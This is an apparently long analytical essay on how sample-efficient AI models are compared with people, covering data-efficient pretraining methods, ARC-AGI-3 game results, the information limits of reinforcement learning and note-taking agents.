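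Branwen proposes that the brain is far larger than it needs to be to store what it knows, and that this excess helps it find general rules instead of memorising examples. To imitate it, developers would train a model with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, making very large adjustments at each step. Such a model would perform badly until late in training and, like people, remember few details. The proposal would explain why GPT-3 makes mistakes that no person would, even though it can recite pages of text from memory.

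It would also help with a puzzle that the size explanation creates. GPT-3 has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but it doesn't seem to store less than a five-hundredth as much knowledge as a person. That would make the brain very inefficient if synapses serve mainly to store knowledge, but not if the extra ones help people generalise.

However, the essay also mentions children who develop surprisingly well after losing half the brain, and chimpanzees that rival some people in ingenuity with brains less than a third the size of a human's. These cases fit the Chinchilla law, under which halving a brain-sized network makes little difference to its performance. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn efficiently because they have so many synapses, unless even half a brain has far more than enough.

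Byrnes rejects the idea that people learn from so little data because their brains are so large. He grants that the idea is coherent. Brains could be something like language models with 100 trillion parameters, which would also explain why nobody has built AGI yet. He rejects it because the brain differs from a large language model in so many other ways. People keep learning as they go, and they use a learned model of the world to plan and to judge their actions. The circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Byrnes also thinks the brain has no true imitation learning, whereas pretraining teaches a model to reproduce text.

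These differences make it likely that something besides size matters, but they do not show how much each difference contributes. Byrnes says he has further reasons from neuroscience but does not give them.

The LessWrong post treats size as one of several causes. It argues that evolution favoured larger brains because a lifetime limits how much an animal can experience, while a species can grow a larger brain if it can find the food to run it. AI companies were limited by compute instead, so they chose smaller networks and more data. This explains why brains are so much larger than models, but by the measured scaling laws, size accounts for at most a small part of the difference in how much data they need.

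Branwen calls the proposal speculative and suggests testing it by training multi-trillion-parameter models for relatively few steps, then giving them hard problems in arithmetic and image recognition. A positive result would mean that the curve changes at sizes well beyond those used to derive the published scaling laws. The existing evidence gives no particular reason to expect that, so the critic's premise holds if only size changes. Larger models that learn in the same way will still need more text than a person does.

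## Training methods that get more from the same data

Making a model larger reduces the text it needs by only a limited amount, but developers can also change how a model learns from each page. They had little reason to do this while text was plentiful, but it is becoming scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that each year, web text grows by 3 percent while developers quadruple the compute they use for pretraining. Since 2025, researchers have tested many ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text. In small experiments, the best of these methods cut the text needed by a factor of five to ten, but usually required much more compute.

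### Repeating the same text

The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. According to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model for up to four epochs, or passes over the data, worked almost as well as training it on the same number of new tokens. Further passes helped less and less. Four passes over a text take as much compute as one pass over four times as much text, so a developer can get nearly the same result from a quarter of the text without using more compute.

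More recent work suggests that this rule holds only at certain scales. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, added repeated text to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η D′)^β

D is the number of new tokens and D′ the number of repeated ones. η is the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a new one, so it is 1 if repeats are as good as new text and 0 if they are worthless. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that η falls with each pass. However long training lasts, repeats are never worth more than R* times the new text, where

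R* = K × (D / N)^ρ × N^σ

The fitted exponents are −0.42 for ρ and −0.41 for σ, so the number of parameters almost cancels out and R* depends mainly on the amount of new text. With 200 million new tokens, repetition can add the equivalent of about 22 times that much new text. With GPT-3's 300 billion, it can add the equivalent of about another 300 billion, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion, only about 15 percent more. The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest dataset in the experiments had 30 billion new tokens, and the exponents are uncertain. But if the trend holds, repetition helps least at the scale where leading developers work.

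### Regularisation and ensembles

Repeating data stops helping because the model overfits. *Pre-training under infinite compute* studied this with 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, too many passes over the data made the loss rise again, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a model less than half its size.

Weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual solved the problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it away from zero. As models grew, the loss approached a floor of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the standard way. The standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that floor, and 2.09 times as much to match the largest model the researchers actually trained.

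Ensembles saved more data. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, each from a different random start, whose predictions are averaged. Each model tends to pick up different patterns, so together they miss less. Three models of 300 million parameters reached a lower loss than the limit for a single model of any size. The researchers estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 by extrapolating first to infinitely many models and then to models of infinite size. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters. The standard method already repeats its text, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition.

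Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can retain most of the ensemble's improvement. The researchers had eight models generate text together, then trained one new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of the improvement. Even when the generated text came from just one model, a new model of the same design did better than the first, as long as the mixture included real text.

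The paper reports a 17.5-fold data saving on mathematical text. The researchers took a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three maths tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. But the comparison favours the ensemble, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and they might have helped the model trained on 73 billion too.

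The savings were similar at every dataset size tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves predict that they would persist with more text. Qin and colleagues found that repeating text helps less as the amount of text grows, so the savings may shrink, but nobody has tested these ensembles near the scale of a leading model.

### Diffusion models

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a page trains it on the same predictions. A diffusion language model trains by hiding a random share of the tokens and predicting them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Because each pass hides different tokens, the model has new predictions to learn and can train on the same text many more times before it overfits.

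Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when text is limited and both kinds train for long enough. In their largest comparison, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matching ordinary model after about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code, or 1.5 trillion tokens in all. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters, trained on only 1 billion different tokens and scored over 56 percent on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage. GPT-3 scored 79.3 percent with 300 times as much text and 175 times as many parameters. One billion tokens is still nearly four times the language a person encounters by adulthood.

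Researchers disagree about the cause of diffusion models' advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better when their training includes similar noise and weight decay. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but did not close the gap. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the ordinary design, which suits existing software and hardware, and adds only the varied training exercises used for diffusion models. If this works, the benefit has little to do with diffusion itself.

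### Making new text from old

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the training text so that the same facts appear in several wordings, which makes them easier for a model to use. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started with 200 million tokens and a 300-million-parameter model. They had an outside model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. This cut the real text needed by a factor of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the factor to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting reasoning that led from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80.

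As with the phi models, some of the gain may come from knowledge in the outside model's own training text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found this effect with another outside rewriter. Training only on its rewrites greatly improved predictions of maths and code, and they traced the improvement to the better maths and code text in the rewriter's training data.

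They also ran a cleaner test. They took 5 billion tokens of web text, trained a rewriter on it, and used its rewrites to train a new model of the same size. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best one trained on the original text alone. A model can therefore gain from rewriting without a larger teacher. The extra cost is moderate:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

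N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R is the share of the training text that it rewrites. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and rewrites all the text, the total is two thirds more than for ordinary training, not counting the rewriter's own training.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to generate new documents for the training mixture. To do this well, the model has to identify what a document is about and write something different on the same theme. According to the LessWrong post that Byrnes disputes, Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The method beat simply repeating the original text, and achieved up to about 60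 percent of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much different text would have brought. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of the text, a 60 percent gain is equivalent to having about six times as much text.

Training on data that contains no language can help a model learn language faster. Before ordinary training, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model could predict it only by working out the rule from what came earlier. After about 160 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. They also report that this worked better than first training the model on ten times as much web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when they reset the attention layers. The model had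 apparently learned a general tendency to look for rules in its input, which may be one of the things evolution gave people.

### Contests and companies

Entrants in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest run by Q Labs, combine many of these ideas to reach the lowest loss they can from 100 million tokens of web text. That is about 75 million words, roughly what an average child hears by the age of 12. In March 2026 Q Labs announced that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched the loss a standard model would reach with a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

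Entrants in the contest got more from the same data by using far more compute. On the track with almost no limit on computing, they lowered the loss from 3.402 in February to 3.001 in late April. The first run took the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip running for about 6 hours. The April record took nearly 2,200 chip-hours, about 350 times as many, and roughly 20,000 times the compute needed to train a small model on a single pass through the text.

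But some improvements require little extra compute. On a track limited to one hour on eight chips, entrants reduced the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 over the same two months, while the running time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. They did this through small changes, such as shuffling the documents between passes, averaging the model's parameters over the last part of training, and predicting several tokens at once. Better methods therefore account for about half of the total drop in loss, although even the one-hour runs use about a hundred times as much compute as a single pass.

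A related contest counts the training steps needed to reach a fixed loss. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs adjusting the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and other settings. They cut the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. There may be little left to gain from tuning the existing kind of optimiser.

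Investors have put large sums into the problem. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in San Francisco in late 2025, wants to train models with less data and compute. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). One of its founders, Asher Spector, expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. The company has no product yet, so its valuation reflects what a solution might be worth and isn't evidence that one is close.

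### Learning inside a world model

In reinforcement learning, having little data usually means having few attempts at a task. A program can compensate by learning a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and then practising in it.

EfficientZero V2 (2024) gets more from the same amount of play in Atari games. It learns to predict the results of actions in a compressed form, simulates a few promising actions before each move, and reanalyzes old experience as its model improves. After about two hours of play per game, its average score was 2.43 times the human standard and its median was 1.29 times. LASER, one of the programs Dorner compared, trained on 500 times as much play. EfficientZero V2 still does badly at some games with rare rewards, where earlier experience helps people.

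Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game. It built a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside the simulator. It did much better than earlier programs that had imitated a hundred times as much recorded play. With the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the model learned to predict the effects of actions almost as well as it did with key presses for all of them.

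These are the largest gains of any method here, but they may be hard to repeat outside games. The post that Byrnes disputes argues that AI companies have had little need for learned world models, because they train language models mostly on tasks such as programming, where running the real thing takes little time or money. World models would help more where each attempt is slow or expensive, as in the months-long projects in the critic's argument, but nobody has yet built one that is general and accurate enough for that. Driving suggests that world models may not remove the need for large amounts of data, since Waymo and Tesla both train in learned simulators and still use enormous amounts of it.

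### Paying for data with compute

The table compares the methods' savings on language. The figure for bootstrapped pretraining is the estimate above, and the last column leaves out the cost of developing each method.

| Method | Model and data | Compared with | Saving in text | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | Various | One pass over new text | Nearly 4 times | None |
| Regularised ensemble | 5 models of 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | Tuned repetition | 3.75 times | Several large models, many passes |
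| Rewriting, with reasoning added | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | Regularised repetition | 1.8 times | An outside model's writing |
| Bootstrapped pretraining | 3 and 6 billion parameters, up to 1 trillion tokens | Repetition | Up to about 6 times | Training a second model, generating text |
| Cellular automata first | About 160 million extra tokens | Ordinary training | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Very little |
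| Slowrun ensemble | 10 models of 1.8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | Standard model | 10 times | Many large models, many passes |

Most methods that greatly reduce the data needed require far more computation per token of text. World models also use more computation because they replace real experience with simulated practice. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* cites earlier work in which diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models when both made only a single pass through the training text.

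The LessWrong post concludes that future gains in sample efficiency will increasingly require more compute. This is probably partly a selection effect. Developers adopt a method that saves both text and compute as soon as someone finds it, and it becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons, so the methods left unused are those that need more compute. The cellular automata and the one-hour Slowrun records show that people are still finding improvements that need little extra compute, but so far these have been small.

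This weakens the part of the critic's argument that treats fast learning and a huge training budget as alternatives, because a developer with a large budget can use it to make models learn faster. Byrnes would not count this as progress towards the way people learn, but the argument about transformative AI depends on whether it is useful in practice.

### Whether sample efficiency has improved since GPT-3

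These experiments show what developers could do with limited text. It is harder to say how much better leading models have become at learning from text, because progress is usually measured in money or compute. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years, to about $73. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its method matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro on private code with about a forty-eighth of the training compute. Cheaper chips lower the cost of training, and a smaller model lowers the compute, even if the model trains on as much text as before.

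Better text also counts as progress on these measures, although the learner has not changed. *FLUX* (2026) describes an improved way of extracting and filtering web pages. A model trained on 39 billion tokens of the resulting text matched one trained on an established collection, with 34 percent less compute. The same model so needed about a third less text, because the text was better. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks it plausible that better data accounts for a large part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) still lists sample efficiency among the main weaknesses of current AI.

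In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because companies train them on more, better and more varied data. His evidence is that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but cannot copy unpublished training techniques that way, so data must matter most. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because techniques also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, and competitors can discover them independently.

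A direct test would train one model with the methods of 2020 and another with today's methods on the same text, with enough compute for each to reach its best performance. No one has published such a comparison for the leading models. Small experiments suggest that today's methods would be much more sample-efficient, perhaps by a factor of ten. The evidence suggests that researchers know how to train models on much less text than GPT-3 needed. Leading developers have not yet had to do so and have mostly chosen to save compute instead, which makes their models less sample-efficient than they could be.

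### How much of the human advantage remains

GPT-3 trained on about 1,100 times as much language as an adult has encountered. If the tenfold saving from the Slowrun contest held at GPT-3's scale, a model could match GPT-3 with 30 billion tokens, which is still about 110 times as much as an adult has encountered.

Multiplying the separate savings together gives a more generous estimate. Ensembles save a factor of 5.17 at their theoretical limit, rewriting with added reasoning 1.8, cellular automata 1.5, better filtering 1.5, and four passes over the text 4. The product is about 84, which would leave a factor of 13. This is surely too optimistic. Kim and colleagues found that the benefits of rewriting and ensembles add to each other, but most of the other combinations are untested. Several of the methods work by preventing overfitting, so their benefits probably overlap. Repetition also seems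 to help less as the amount of text grows.

These estimates compare losses, and results on tests of ability are less encouraging. After several years of BabyLM contests, models trained on 100 million words still score only slightly above chance on EWoK, the test of world knowledge. On Atari games, by contrast, programs can now match people after two hours of play, even though they start without the earlier experience that people have.

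As of December 2026, no known method closes the difference for language, so the critic's second premise still holds there. But the remaining difference is probably closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold, and developers can now reduce it by spending more on compute.

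## How much data a trained model needs for a new task

The hundredfold difference in language is for learning from scratch. The critic's third premise is about marginal sample efficiency, which is how much more data a pretrained model needs to learn a new task. The evidence on this is mixed. In 2026 the leading models learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person, using only what was in their input. But when developers want a model to retain a skill in its parameters, they still hire hundreds of experts and run hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

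### Learning from the input

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one solved example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100. In one test, GPT-3 had to restore a word that had punctuation marks and spaces inserted between its letters. It got 8 percent right with only the instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with a hundred. The researchers thought such puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training text, so GPT-3 seemed to have learned the task from the examples in its input.

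The model's parameters don't change during this kind of learning. A transformer computes a set of numbers for each token in its input, and attention lets the numbers at one position draw on those at earlier positions. The model's calculation for the new puzzle therefore depends on the solved puzzles above it. Researchers have found one simple mechanism of this kind inside trained models. Attention picks out an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the model then raises the probability of the token that followed it.

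In-context learning counts as learning because sample efficiency depends only on how performance improves with data, wherever the learner stores the result. Brown and colleagues described pretraining as meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning new things through its own internal process. Pretraining changes the parameters slowly, over billions of tokens, and the resulting model can learn a new task from a page or two of text.

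GPT-3's results left it unclear how much the model had learned from the examples. It had already learned the words in training, so the examples may mainly have shown what the puzzle required. In a similar test with words spelled backwards, it got fewer than 1 percent right even after a hundred examples. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not always tell whether GPT-3 was learning a task or recognising one from its training. A better test would use rules that were not in the model's training data.

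### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, by how efficiently a system gains new skills. The foundation's own studio built the test's 135 games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, but isn't told what these do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

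The designers tried to make knowledge of the outside world useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, only basics such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation published 25 of the games and tests leading models on 55 harder ones.

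A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. Only inputs that affect the game count as actions, so a player can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level,

level score = (human baseline / actions the AI took)²

with a maximum of 115 percent. The human baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent. The test stops an AI that has used five times the baseline, when finishing would earn it only 4 percent. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a game's total cannot exceed 100 percent.

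Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models in March 2026, at 0.5 percent. Finishing only the first level of a six-level game at the human pace earns nearly 5 percent, so these models either failed most of the easy levels or needed several times as many actions as people.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, which also scored below 1 percent. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as *Tetris* and *Frogger*, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. They sometimes won despite misunderstanding the rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept acting on this belief in the second level, which no longer worked there, and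 never recovered.

### How the scores rose

Part of the later improvement came from letting models remember more. In the foundation's standard setup, a model could carry forward notes it chose to write, but it lost its private reasoning after each action. The setup also discarded the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI changed the setup to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

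In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for the test. The headline's claim is weaker than it looks because Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent on the harder ones, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

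ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups: the standard one and the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning and summarises long records. The table gives scores on the harder games.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
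| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores for the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's 97.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives only one score per model. That score must be for the adapter setup, because Fable's standard score is lower and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only the standard and adapter setups for models like Fable.

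GPT-6 Astra was the first model to beat the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. That run scored 98.6 percent, below Astra's best adapter score of 99.9 percent.

Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that this comparison mixes the two setups. In the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for models released only months apart. Memory mattered more than long reasoning before each action. With its reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, well above its best standard score.

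Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game, then used these notes to plan several actions ahead. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need to explore more. But once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

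### What the game scores are worth

The human baseline is harder to beat than the average tester's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. Each game had at least two testers who finished it, but the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42 percent, succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent. Astra therefore did much better than an ordinary person trying the games.

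However, counting actions favours a player that thinks a lot before it acts. The testers earned a bonus for each game they finished but nothing for using fewer actions, and pressing a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted. Actions are still the right measure for the critic's argument, in which real experience is scarce and developers can buy more computation.

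Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened with the earlier ARC tests, which used static puzzles. While working on one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although its instructions had not mentioned them. ARC Prize cannot see what data a company trained its models on. If Astra was trained on thousands of similar games, it still learned each new one quickly, but its general skill at such games took much more data to acquire than the scores indicate.

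The games are also short and simple compared with most work. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Slow learning may not be why they fell short, but near-perfect scores on the games evidently do not guarantee good office work.

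Even so, the results contradict the third premise for at least one kind of task. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, published in April, argued that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", because they could reason well only in fields that their training had covered. Five months later, Astra worked out the rules of new games from a few dozen or a few hundred actions. This supports the idea that a model can learn quickly in small, closed worlds if it can keep a record of what it has seen, although playing a game does not change Astra's parameters.

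### Putting a skill into the parameters

To make a skill permanent, developers usually start with demonstrations. An expert writes out how to do a task, and the model trains to predict the expert's text token by token, as in pretraining. This can work with fairly little data when the model already has most of the ability. For uses such as chatbots, OpenAI advised customers fine-tuning GPT-3 to provide at least 500 examples and to train on them only once or twice.

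Harder skills also require reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts. In a common method called GRPO, the model tries the same task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from the task.

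This makes it hard to teach a model something it can hardly do at all. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers need so many expert demonstrations because these make success likely enough for reinforcement learning to take over. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, but if its chance per attempt is one in a million, that falls to 0.1 percent.

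Patel regards reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. A developer uses computation to find good attempts, then trains the model to reproduce them, much as the model is trained on text from the internet. The demonstrations that come before this step are often very specific. Patel describes advertisements seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

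According to Patel, a person can learn within hours to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control. Companies have recorded millions of hours of demonstrations, yet the robots they train still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves. This comparison is less fair than the one with office work, because the person starts with years of practice at moving and handling things, while a language model has little.

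A model probably doesn't need hundreds of experts per skill. A company sells the model to many customers, so it has good reason to keep paying for small improvements in reliability. But companies would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars a year on such data if a page of instructions made their models equally good. The third premise still looks largely right for professional skills, though not for short games.

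### How much a graded attempt can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning takes so much computation. He estimates the most information a model could gain from each token it processes, and compares the figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

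In pretraining, every token provides some information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the next token carries about 11 bits. Once it has also learned to use the preceding text, the next token carries about 3 bits. This fits the Chinchilla law, which gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, or 2.9 bits after dividing by the natural logarithm of 2.

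In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single grade. If the grade is simply pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the grade carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail grade carries 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 90 percent of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99 percent. Making a skill very reliable is especially slow because most grades are predictable and so provide little new information.

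The longer the attempt, the less of that information there is per token. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and an updated version used about 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens. The table shows the ratio for three lengths.

| Tokens per attempt | Most information per token | Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, offers |
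|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 3,000 times as much |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times as much |
| 1 million | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times as much |

Ord rounds the range to between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The difference grows as developers train models on longer tasks. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who asks what will happen when a model practises on month-long projects and gets one bit of information for each.

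The calculation gives only an upper limit on how much a model learns. Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he assumes had about a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training text. At about 30 bits of storage per parameter, GPT-4 had room for 3 bits per token. But at Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it could have retained only about 0.2 bits per token.

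The Chinchilla law supports the same conclusion, since it implies that unlimited parameters and text would lower GPT-3's loss by only 0.31 nats, or about 0.45 bits, per token. The useful advantage of pretraining may therefore be 5 to 15 times smaller than in the table, but it would still be in the hundreds of thousands for million-token attempts.

Ord gives other reasons for caution. Developers can give attempts partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more valuable than others, because whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website is hardly worth learning. Reinforcement learning has also plainly worked, helping to produce models that solve very hard mathematics problems.

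The same arithmetic helps explain why companies pay experts to write worked examples. At 3 bits per token, an example of 10,000 tokens contains up to 30,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail grade contains at most one. Much of the information in the example is just wording, but the example also shows the model how to do each step, and the model can't tell from a grade at the end which step went wrong.

Ord suspects that the real drawback of reinforcement learning is a loss of breadth. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects their developers had not specifically chosen, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills developers select. Training a DeepMind program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another. Ord therefore expected new models to surprise their developers with fewer untrained abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against that,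 unless developers trained on similar games, because learning a new game from the input is a broad ability. Reinforcement learning may be able to teach a model how to learn, in which case the large resources it requires produce more than the skills developers train directly.

Ord's measure also differs from sample efficiency. It counts information per unit of computation, so an attempt that involves a lot of thinking looks inefficient even if it uses little real experience. The limit applies only to the information the grade contributes. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, each action returns at least one picture with 4,096 cells, and Astra can use everything in it to revise its idea of the rules. If a developer trained Astra on the same game and judged all its actions only by a pass or fail at the end, much of what Astra had worked out during the game could be lost.

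### Making what a model learns last

A model that could store such discoveries permanently would learn quickly and keep the skills it gained. Researchers call this continual learning, where a system keeps learning as it works without losing what it learned before. Byrnes doubted that GPT-3 could do this, because it kept nothing from its input. The simplest remedy for this forgetting is to let a model write things down.

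Many of the best results of 2026 come from this approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open model with 176 billion parameters, which ran on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. The model tests its guesses about a game with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which it can still read after the original text is no longer in its input. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest. The contest's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent in the final results, according to Faisal.

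The best entry in a 2025 trial contest scored 12.58 percent. It used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and otherwise relied largely on luck to find a winning sequence. The two contests used different hidden games, so their scores are only roughly comparable. But the newer system did far better without training any parameters on the test games, because its model could already form and check a theory.

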